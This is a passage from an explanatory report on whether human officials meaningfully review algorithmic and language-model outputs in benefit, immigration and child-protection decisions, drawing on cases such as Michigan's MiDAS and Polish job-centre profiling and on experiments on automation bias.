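*Elder v. Gillespie* concerned this newer tool. Under Medicaid rules, the department must keep paying for care if the person appeals in time. Three people alleged that the department had programmed its computers to end or reduce care within ten days of the notice, without staff first checking for appeals. They had asked for their care to continue, and each lost some or all of it for two to three months. The department admitted this but said it was a mistake. The federal appeals court let the case proceed and refused to give the officials immunity at that stage. The claimants' side reports in *Medicaid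 Home-Based Care* that the state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix the appeals process and explain its cuts better.

### Australia: plans that staff would not be able to amend

Australia is preparing something similar for its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for more than 700,000 people. Under the older rules, an official decides which supports are reasonable and necessary after considering the person's evidence, often including reports from therapists and doctors. A person who disagrees can ask the agency for an internal review and then apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace the agency's decision with its own.

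Amendments passed in 2024 provide for a different kind of plan, for which an assessor interviews the person using a standard instrument and the agency calculates a total budget from the result by a fixed method. The agency chose I-CAN, which rates how much support a person needs in different areas of life. In December 2025 Guardian Australia, reporting on a staff briefing about the new system, said that a computer program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. It also said that the tribunal would no longer be able to alter a plan or restore funding, and could only send the case back for another assessment.

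These limits describe an intended system. Parliament passed further legislation in August 2026, and the agency was still updating its guidance later that month, according to NDIS (2026). *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), published on a news site critical of the changes, reports that the bill passed amid denials about automation. *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that in September the government still only planned to use the algorithm, that nobody had validated it, and that Australia's medical devices regulator had not approved it. Anyone disputing a plan today therefore needs to know which version of the Act governs it, because the tribunal's power to substitute its own decision belongs to the older rules, and the 2026 legislation may have changed who can review what.

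If the government goes ahead as reported, what the person says will be able to affect their budget only during the interview. Sending a case back for another assessment would help someone whose assessor misheard an answer or chose the wrong rating, but it wouldn't help the Arkansas amputee, because a second assessor would ask him the same questions, record the same truthful answers and get the same budget. The tribunal could then send the case back again.

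Under the present arrangement, people who can afford several specialist reports have probably had an advantage over those who can't. A fixed method with an interview that the agency pays for would reduce that advantage. The agency could keep this benefit and still let an official adjust the budget for needs that the instrument doesn't measure.

### Nevada: a draft ruling from the hearing transcript

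A language model could remedy some of these losses, because it can find the relevant fact in free-text explanations written in many languages and in files too long for an official to read in full. If an office would otherwise leave those explanations unread, it would probably treat claimants better by using a language model.

Nevada's unemployment agency planned to give a model a larger role, drafting rulings on appeals. When someone appeals a refusal of unemployment benefit, an official called an appeals referee hears the claimant and the employer, usually by telephone, and writes a decision. The pandemic left the agency with a backlog of tens of thousands of appeals. In July 2024 a state board approved a contract worth about $1.4 million for a system built on Google's AI. According to a Gizmodo report that September, the system would analyse the hearing transcript and the documents, compare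 the case with state law and earlier decisions, and draft a ruling for the referee to check. An agency manager said this could cut the writing time from several hours to about five minutes in some cases.

At that point the agency was still preparing to launch the system and promised that a human would review every ruling before it went out. The reports describe only a plan, so a claimant appealing in Nevada today should ask whether the referee's decision began as a machine draft.

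One advantage of this design over the other systems discussed here is that the referee hears the party directly. But the model works from a transcript, which may contain recognition errors and doesn't record hesitation or tone. If the model's draft arrives days later, after 20 other hearings, the referee may rely mainly on it to remember the case. Suppose a claimant testified that she quit because her employer had stopped paying overtime, but the draft gives a disagreement about her schedule as the reason. The referee would notice the change only by remembering the testimony or going back to the recording.

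Such a mistake can be hard to undo. A claimant can appeal the referee's decision to a Board of Review and then to court, but under Nevada law the court must accept the board's factual findings if evidence supports them and there is no fraud. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that an altered piece of testimony could become an official finding of fact that the court might be unable to replace.

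The risk would be lower if the referee wrote down the outcome and the main findings straight after the hearing, and only then had the model draft the full text. Writing them down would take perhaps ten minutes, and the draft would have to fit the referee's conclusion. Whether machine-drafted reasons are legally adequate is a separate question.

### How much the summaries leave out

The most relevant test comes from asylum, where a wrong detail can decide the case. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, published by the UK Home Office in April 2025, reports on a pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. The tool saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case, but fewer than half of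 those who used it said it gave them the correct information. In this small pilot, someone checked for bad summaries, and an office using the tool routinely would have to do that checking itself.

Medicine has more precise measurements. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared notes written by a language model with transcripts of the consultations. About 1.5% of the sentences in the notes contained something that the transcript didn't support. The model omitted relevant content from about 3.5% of the transcript sentences, and the clinicians rated about a sixth of those omissions as major. If a model did equally well on benefit hearings, its summary of a 200-sentence transcript would omit relevant content from about seven sentences. On average, about one of those omissions would be major,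 and the official reading the fluent summary would see no sign that anything was missing.

Models also change what they keep. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared nearly 5,000 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Several models often turned a limited finding, such as "the treatment worked in this trial", into a general one, such as "the treatment works". The models' summaries were almost five times as likely to do this as summaries written by people, and asking the models for accuracy made it worse. The study covered scientific texts, but a summary of a claimant's letter could change in the same way. If "My brother helped with the rent in January" becomes "her brother helps with the rent", the office could count help given in one month as regular income.

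The models in these tests are at least a year old, and current ones probably leave out less. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, so current models may not be better on every measure. An authority could easily test its own tool by having officials list the points in 200 real letters, generating the summaries, and counting how many points are missing or changed. The count should give extra weight to points that would have altered the outcome, because an average error rate would not show that a model reliably drops unusual explanations.

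### Ways to recover the lost points

The simplest remedy is for the official to read the original before the summary. In the benefit case, the official would then see the loan and the legal argument, and also the transfer record if they opened the current file and not a copy from day 10. The order matters because someone who has just read that the claimant "received the money from her brother" may skim the letter for confirmation. A typical letter takes a minute or two to read, so an office could do without summaries of short replies. For a three-hour hearing or a 300-page file, reading everything first would use up most of the time the tool saves. For these, the summary is more useful as an index, with a link from each statement to the passage it came from. The official can use the links to check what the summary contains, but not to find what it left out.

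An office can deal with omissions by keeping a list of the party's points and requiring an answer to each before the official can issue the decision. The party should write the list, or at least confirm it, since a list that the model extracts from the letter may omit the same points as the summary. The reply form could have a numbered box for each point and a matching box for the official's answer. The box next to the claimant's argument about repaid loans would then stay empty until the official responded. Italian law already requires something close to this when an authority refuses an application after receiving a reply. An official in a hurry can still fill every box with "considered, does not change the outcome", but identical answers are easier to challenge than a single paragraph that never mentions the loans.

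Letting the party correct the summary helps because she knows best what she meant. The form could display the summary as soon as she submits her text, and she would probably spot the missing loan at once. EU asylum law has long provided a similar safeguard by letting applicants comment on mistranslations and misunderstandings in the record of their interview before the authority decides. In the benefit case, the office should show the claimant everything on the official's screen, because the summary alone would not reveal that the register had restored her café wages.

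This takes the authority little effort, but it gives the party another task. People who read poorly, don't speak the language well or have no reliable internet access are the least likely to find a mistake, and they may also be the most likely to have written something the model summarised incorrectly. The office therefore shouldn't treat silence as agreement with the summary, as Robodebt did with the tax office's figures.

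Direct contact between the party and the decider works best for these people. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point about welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. It thought written submissions were unrealistic for most of them, and it distrusted having a caseworker present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient. The authority's own summarising program is in a somewhat similar position. In a conversation, the official can ask why the brother sent the money, and one answer clears up the confusion left by the form, the database and the summary.

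Conversations are slow, and some people make their case better in writing, so the office should offer a call without requiring one. It can also limit calls to people who dispute a proposed refusal. The official who decides the case must make the call, because a three-line note in the file from a call-centre worker would only give that official another summary.

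## Giving the official the power, information and time to disagree

Suppose the official receives and reads the claimant's whole letter, opens the transfer record and concludes that the €1,800 was a repaid loan. This helps the claimant only if the official can make a different decision from the program's. The law must allow this, and the software must offer a way to do it. The official also needs the evidence behind the program's output, enough training to judge it, enough time, and managers who don't penalise disagreement.

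Some of these obstacles are hard to see from outside. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), officials may hold back from disagreeing with a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. But a lack of power, information or time tends to leave evidence that a party can request and an auditor can look for.

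| What the official needs | How its absence shows in the records |
| --- | --- |
| Legal power | The written delegation lets officials confirm decisions but not change them, or every departure carries a superior's name |
| A working way to depart | The log has no code for a departure, or officials re-enter the party's data until the result changes |
| The underlying evidence | The access log shows that officials opened the score or summary but not the documents |
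| Training | Course materials explain the screens but not the system's known mistakes |
| Time | Confirmations follow each other within seconds, or the daily caseload needs more minutes than the day contains |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Officials must justify departures but not acceptances, or their appraisals count departures against them |

A single record often has a possible innocent explanation. An official may have opened no documents because the party sent none. The records are more persuasive together, as when a letter is on file, the access log shows that nobody opened it, and the official confirmed the decision four seconds after confirming the previous one.

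An official can have most of these things and still be unable to help. The Arkansas nurses were trained and could see the amputee in front of them, but they had no power to add hours. In Poland, clerks had the power to disagree but hardly ever used it.

### Poland: clerks who could say no

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) uses internal ministry documents to reconstruct how this worked. The software answered eight of the 24 questions in a questionnaire from data the job centre already held, such as age, gender and education. A clerk filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from preset answers.

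The software scored each answer from 0 to 8, with higher scores meaning the person would be harder to employ. It combined the scores into two weighted totals, called distance from the labour market and readiness to enter or return to it. It then compared these with fixed boundaries and recommended a profile, which the clerk could accept or change.

Profile I was for people who needed little help. Profile II gave access to the widest range of programmes, but people who didn't cooperate faced sanctions. People in profile III, many of whom were ill, disabled or addicted, had no right to the regular programmes, and job centres could offer them little else. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, puts the shares at 2%, 65% and 33%, so clerks who accepted the recommendations closed off most help for about one person in three.

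Accounts of the scheme often say clerks changed about 0.6% of the recommendations. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics of "just under 1 in 100 cases", while Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a figure below 4%. By any of these figures, clerks accepted more than 96% of the recommendations.

According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks accepted the recommended profiles mainly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail. They also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The procedure also discouraged disagreement, because clerks had to justify a profile only if it differed from the recommended one.

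The clerks probably did not simply agree with the software. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Some clerks also adjusted the answers they entered so that the software would recommend the profile they preferred. The log would record these cases as acceptances, which is one reason an override rate is weak evidence by itself. An unemployed person's result could therefore depend on whether the clerk was willing to change the answers.

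The clerks probably also lacked information that would have made them more sceptical. The ministry kept the scoring formula secret. It had tuned the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others, and it later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. The boundaries weren't based on any statistical analysis of people's needs, so a clerk who deferred to profile III as a careful expert estimate of someone's prospects was mistaken.

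Job centres differed a good deal in how much they relied on the computer. AlgorithmWatch reports that it made the final decision in many areas but was only one part of a broader assessment in others. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same scheme, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect whether frontline staff can oversee such a system. Adding an override button addresses only the technology.

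The scheme ended for a different reason. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that an act of parliament, not a government regulation, had to specify the data used for profiling. The government then changed the law to abolish the scoring by December 2019.

### The Home Office: reasons only for a rejection

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration action in individual cases. Privacy International, a campaign group, examined training materials that the department disclosed. The materials mention recommendations about EU Settlement Scheme applications, immigration bail conditions, and removals from the country. According to the group, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

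The Home Office describes the tool differently. In a statement that the ICO quotes in a freedom of information case, the department said that staff consider each recommendation, have no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and are encouraged to reject a recommendation if the action isn't appropriate.

Officials can be formally free to reject recommendations and still be under pressure to accept them. Suppose an official receives 100 recommendations a day and must spend four minutes explaining each rejection. Rejecting 30 takes two hours longer than accepting them all, and an official who is behind on the day's work will feel that difference whatever is written in the user guide.

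There is a good case for requiring reasons when an official departs from a recommendation, because they help managers notice prejudice or carelessness and help the authority correct the tool. But an official can also be prejudiced or careless in accepting a recommendation. A rule that requires reasons only for departures leaves the person affected without an explanation when they are most likely to need one. Under such a rule, the file explains why an official rejected a recommendation to tighten someone's bail conditions, but if the official accepted it, the file may contain nothing that the person can answer. Privacy International quotes migrants' lawyers who say that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) records that the group complained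 to the ICO about IPIC and another Home Office tool in August 2025.

An authority can remove the imbalance by asking for a sentence whether the official agrees or disagrees. Requiring one only when the party has sent something would limit the extra work.

### Michigan: investigators with the wrong wage figures

An official with the power and willingness to disagree can still repeat the system's mistake if both rely on the same bad evidence. This appears to have happened often in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS from October 2013 to August 2015 to find fraud. The program decided some cases by itself and passed others to an investigator.

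The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

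A better-known figure, the 93% error rate in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. In the final figures, a reversal meant that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. In most of these cases it still thought that the person had been overpaid, though without intending to cheat. The figures also don't show that investigators halved the error rate, because the agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with an investigator as also including contact with the claimant, and people who could be reached may have differed from those who never answered.

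Still, 44% is a very high error rate for fraud accusations that a person had looked at. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons. By then, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them.

In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefit. Robodebt made the same mistake with annual income. Employers reported wages by the quarter and often didn't supply a weekly breakdown, even when the agency asked for one during the review. An investigator who checked the program's arithmetic against the quarterly total would have found it correct. More time with the file wouldn't have helped much, because the file didn't show what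 the person had earned each week.

Another 15% of the reversals, or about 1,000 cases, came after staff reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, or about 500 cases, the agency already had the information it needed on file. The claimant had supplied it after the decision, but nobody had acted on it, and the claimant remained accused of fraud.

The agency could have prevented several of these mistakes by barring a fraud finding until someone had obtained weekly wages, and by automatically reopening a case when a document arrived late. In August 2015 it stopped deciding fraud cases by computer and left them to trained staff. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. STPP (2024), a policy programme at the University of Michigan, reports a further settlement of $20 million.

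*Computer Says No!* (Elyounes, 2021) compares MiDAS with a Dutch welfare fraud system that automated only the collection and analysis of data. The Dutch examiners had a well-defined role in deciding cases and more room for judgment, although the algorithm in effect chose whom they investigated. That arrangement gives officials a reason to look for evidence beyond the output, whereas an official who receives a finished accusation is more likely to check whether it is internally consistent.

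Training affects whether officials know what evidence to look for. Calo and Citron recount that officials in the Arkansas litigation admitted they did not know how the care-hours system worked. The agency and its partners also conceded in court that they had missed the errors the claimants found, and often lacked the expertise to detect them. A benefits office could train its officials without teaching them programming. It could show them 20 past cases in which the program was wrong, including some where it counted a loan as income, and ask them to find the mistake in each.

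The EDPS suggests that systems should also display a confidence score, which indicates how reliable an output is likely to be. This can help with a machine-learning system, but a score for the €500 rule would show complete confidence even if the rule wrongly counted the deposit as income. For such a rule, it is more useful to follow another EDPS suggestion and have the system pass a case to an official when its records conflict with what the person has declared.

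### A day with 140 files

Time is the easiest of these conditions to quantify. Suppose an official at the benefits office has 140 files to decide in a working day of 420 minutes. Checking the program's output takes one minute per file, which leaves 280 minutes. Reading a party's submission properly, with its attachments and the relevant parts of the file, takes eight minutes. The official can therefore read 35 submissions, or those in a quarter of the files.

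At eight minutes per submission, the official can just read them all if no more than 35 parties have written. If 70 parties have written, the official must leave half the submissions unread, spend four minutes on each, or finish fewer files. At two minutes each, the official could skim something in all 140 files, so an authority that thinks eight minutes is too long should time its staff reading real submissions.

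The calculation includes no time for acting on a submission. Correcting a result might take another 20 minutes, because the official has to recalculate the benefit, write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. Reading ten submissions and correcting all ten results would use up the 280 minutes. The more results the official has to correct, the less time remains to check the others.

An authority can work out a manageable caseload by dividing the 420 minutes by the average time per file:

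files per day = 420 ÷ (1 + 8*s* + 20*c*)

Here *s* is the share of files with a submission and *c* is the share that need correcting. If half the files have a submission and one in ten needs correcting, the average file takes seven minutes and the official can handle 60. A manager who assigns 140 has decided that officials won't read many of the submissions, even without telling them to skip any.

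A party can use the same calculation in a challenge, with the authority's own figures for cases and staff. This gives the authority something specific to explain, though it won't prove that the official ignored a particular letter, since the official may have read that one and skipped others.

### 1.3 million students and a 15-minute reply

A court obtained figures of this kind after US immigration officials terminated thousands of foreign students' records in spring 2025. The records are in SEVIS, a database that schools use to check that students are meeting the conditions of their stay. Akshar Patel, one of these students, sued. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) contains the answers that Andre Watson, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, gave to the judge's questions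 on 29 April.

Watson said that staff had run just under 1.3 million students' names through a national crime database. The database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran the names in batches over two to three weeks. They got more than 16,000 matches, narrowed them to just over 6,400, and sent those to the State Department. The State Department revoked roughly 3,000 visas and asked that other students' records be terminated because their visas had expired.

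If 20 employees worked seven hours a day for 15 days and did nothing else, they had about eight minutes for each of the 16,000 matches. With ten employees and ten days, they had less than three minutes. Either would be enough to check a student's identity and glance at the charge. Watson testified that his staff had sorted the matches by charge and outcome, and the government later found only 23 cases in which they had matched the wrong person.

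One batch shows how little time the later steps took. Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students at 4:58 pm on 1 April. The department replied at 3:35 pm the next day, asking for the records of students without a valid visa to be terminated and asking how to prioritise revoking the visas of the rest. Fifteen minutes later, a division chief at Homeland Security ordered staff to terminate the records of everyone on the list. That is 1.2 seconds per student, although the chief was presumably relying on the earlier checks.

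Watson maintained that "each record was scrutinized based on the criminal history". But Patel's history consisted of a citation for reckless driving, and the government's own record listed the case as dismissed. He had also disclosed it to government agencies at least twice. If someone scrutinised his record, they had either no instruction to spare students like him or no power to do so. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reported that the only individual review was a check that both databases referred to the same person. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide by the American Institute of Physics, says it remains unclear whether case-by-case review spared anyone.

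The students had no opportunity to explain. Patel's lawyer represented about 125 of them and knew of none who had received notice. Judge Ana Reyes pointed out that Patel would have answered a letter by saying that he was in the country lawfully, and the government's lawyer confirmed at the hearing that he was. This lawyer described a termination as a red flag for the school to follow up, not a loss of legal status, but acknowledged that some schools had kept students out of classes because of it. The government had said on 25 April that it would restore the records, at least temporarily. By then it had lost in dozens of cases, according to WBHM's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*.

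More time per record would probably not have helped Patel much. The staff had matched the right person to the right citation, but their mistake was treating a dismissed driving case as grounds for action. To correct that, an official needed permission to disagree with the list's purpose, or at least to remove people from it.

### Who takes the blame for a confirmed mistake

Judge Reyes wanted to know who had ordered the terminations. The government had blacked out the division chief's name in the documents, and she told its lawyer to provide it before the hearing ended, which he did. The lawyer couldn't say who had selected "failure to maintain status" as the reason for terminating Patel's record, and he conceded that it was not necessarily the right reason. He guessed that a contractor or junior employee had picked the only menu option with room for a comment.

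Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, has argued that identifying the person who clicked can be a way of avoiding accountability. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the system and those responsible for it.

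She starts by observing that control over a complex system is spread among designers, managers, operators and the software, while people still tend to assign responsibility as if one person were in charge. The operator is the easiest to identify, having acted last. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the command to close it had been sent. The operators nevertheless received much of the blame for misunderstanding what was happening.

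Suppose the claimant in the benefit case is evicted after the refusal, and an inquiry finds her unopened letter. The office can truthfully say that the official had the power to change the result and had been told to use it. It is less likely to mention that the official had three minutes per file. An official with formal power but no time to use it is therefore worse off than one with no power, because the blame looks deserved.

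Green (2021) makes a similar criticism of public authorities in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green argues that requiring a person to oversee an algorithm lets vendors and agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm the algorithm does. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit that evidence to democratic review, before adopting the algorithm. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, similarly object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it reassures people without specifying what the human does.

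Elish's argument fits public administration only in part. A nuclear accident or a plane crash gets a close investigation, but a wrongly refused benefit hardly ever gets one. The Polish clerks worried about being blamed for departing from the software, not for following it, and in Michigan the state paid the settlement rather than its investigators. The larger danger is that an authority treats a fault in the system as one person's carelessness, reminds its staff to be thorough, and leaves the caseload at 140.

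Naming an official, as Italian law does, is also valuable because the party and the courts then know whom to question. Much of what is known about the student records came out because Judge Reyes could question Watson. He hadn't ordered the terminations and didn't know what the State Department had done with the names, but he could say how many people had checked them, how long it took, and which offices were involved. Even those facts would have been hard to obtain if the decision had been anonymous.

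Naming an official is useful because someone must then answer questions about the decision, including who else was responsible for it. That doesn't mean the named official should be punished. An official who had the evidence, the power and enough time to disagree, but ignored the claimant's letter, deserves the blame. If the official had only three minutes to review the case, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the caseload.

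An authority can record on each file who approved the system's rules and who set the number of cases, alongside the name of the official who signed. It could also give officials a third option besides "accept" and "reject", marked "not reviewed", and promise not to penalise them for using it. Managers would dislike this option because a refusal marked this way would be a fully automated decision, which the authority would need a law to permit. But an official with 140 files would no longer have to sign for letters they had not been given time to read.

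## What experiments show about people who review algorithmic advice

An official who has the power, evidence and time to depart from a program's output may still follow it when it is wrong. An authority's records are a poor guide to how often this happens, because in most cases nobody knows the right answer. Researchers running an experiment do know it, so they can give some participants wrong advice and compare them with participants who decide without it.

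Researchers also look for mistakes other than automation bias. People may reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, or accept advice only when it fits what they already believed. A high rate of agreement doesn't show which of these is happening. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on simulated parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations, but agreeing with a correct recommendation is not a mistake. Tests that give people wrong advice, or advice that conflicts with other evidence, are more informative.

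### Early experiments

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, published three Dutch experiments in 2023. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Those told it came from an algorithm followed it no more often than the others did, both in the first experiment, with 605 participants, and in the second, with 904. If people trusted machines too much, the algorithm group should have followed it more often.

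The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective acceptance, but it took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

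Their test for automation bias is also rather narrow. Officials would pass it if they followed an algorithm and a human expert equally readily, even if they ignored the contrary evidence both times.

Police officers were similarly selective. Selten (2021) gave 124 of them advice from a mock algorithm and found no automation bias but probable confirmation bias. The published version, *Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), reports that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. At the benefits office, an official who already suspects claimants of hiding income might accept a proposed refusal without checking it, yet examine a proposed approval closely.

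In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked lay participants recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would break the conditions of their release. Participants who were shown a risk score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone. They couldn't tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and seeing the score led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

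In 2021, Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to make decisions as well as predictions. The scores made the predictions more accurate, but they also changed how much people cared about risk. In a task about government loans, participants became more cautious and gave 8.3% less aid. In the pretrial task, the change increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. An official who sees a fraud score might likewise read a claimant's whole letter but give less weight to the parts that aren't about fraud.

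Such results may not apply to officials, because the participants were not officials themselves. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support for this doubt. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had no stake in the outcome and no knowledge of the subject. The studies of experts doing something like their real work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

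The survey's explanation is that online workers try to finish as many tasks as possible and have little reason to check the advice. But an official with 140 files to clear in a day is in much the same position. The studies with professionals are probably a better guide to how a social worker with time to think would act, while the online studies may be closer to mass administration than their participants' backgrounds suggest.

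### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay money or keep it. The researchers used the results as a proxy for how well the participants would do as employees or borrowers, and trained models to predict those results.

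In one experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times. They earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well. About a third decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

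The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. This slight influence still changed which applicants were disadvantaged. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI the difference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also disadvantaged Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

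Professionals who departed from the advice nearly half the time still passed on the system's discrimination, so a high override rate is not enough to show that a review is independent. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the frequent overrides as algorithm aversion, since the professionals would have earned more by following either AI throughout. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

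The experiment applies best to officials who choose between people, for example when allocating social housing or training places. It is less informative about officials who apply an income limit. The professionals also had only six facts about each applicant, and the applicants couldn't add anything.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

For benefit decisions, the most relevant recent experiment is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested language-model advice with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules, on subjects where benefit agencies often make mistakes. A control group of 31 worked unaided and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers prepared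 the suggestions in advance and set the share of correct ones at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%, so the results depend less on how good any particular model is.

The suggestions helped on average. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots, which were right 53–73% of the time, scored 57%, while those with nearly perfect ones, right at least 96% of the time, scored 76%. But on the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 38% to 20%. Accuracy fell most on questions that caseworkers would usually have known how to answer.

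| Difficulty | Accuracy without a suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Share of suggestions that must be correct to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the reported averages. If a share *p* of suggestions is correct, expected accuracy is *p* times the accuracy with correct suggestions plus (1 − *p*) times the accuracy with wrong ones. The break-even point is the value of *p* at which this equals unaided accuracy. Almost any chatbot would help on hard questions, but on easy ones, a chatbot that was right 80% of the time would leave caseworkers slightly less accurate than having none. The comparison included only four easy questions, so their break-even point of 81% is rough.

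Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy also had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. The suggestions saved almost no time. The median question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

The same people also ignored a lot of good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, though they could have gotten every one right by copying its answers. So improving the system doesn't eliminate people's errors in reviewing its advice.

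These percentages may not hold in a benefits office. The caseworkers in the experiment advise applicants on a dozen or more programmes, and an official who decides food stamp claims knows those rules better. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up. About 37% failed a demanding attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too. Most importantly, each question included all the relevant facts about the client. The experiment therefore tested whether caseworkers knew, for example, the rule on cash from a relative, but not whether they would open a letter to find out that the cash was a loan.

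### Child protection workers who used the advice well

The most favourable result comes from a randomised trial of officials' real decisions in an American county's child protection agency (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discuss new reports of abuse or neglect and choose which families to investigate. For a random selection of families in the trial (N = 4,681), the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. The workers could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

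When teams had access to the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated about the same share of families but chose different ones. They also stopped investigating Black children with low scores more often than other children with low scores. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, though these estimates were not statistically significant.

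The workers didn't investigate high-scoring children more often, so they didn't get these results by obeying the score. The score seems, from their discussion notes, to have saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the caller had just reported. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done alone. They point out that the workers had information the algorithm lacked, understood what went into the score, and discussed each case as a group.

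Officials have also caught wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child maltreatment hotline whose risk-scoring tool had displayed some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could presumably see from the call and the family's records that something was wrong.

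In another study of child welfare workers, *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores but were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When caseworkers disagreed with the algorithm, they said it relied too much on historical data and didn't take account of the context. They did not object in principle to using such a tool.

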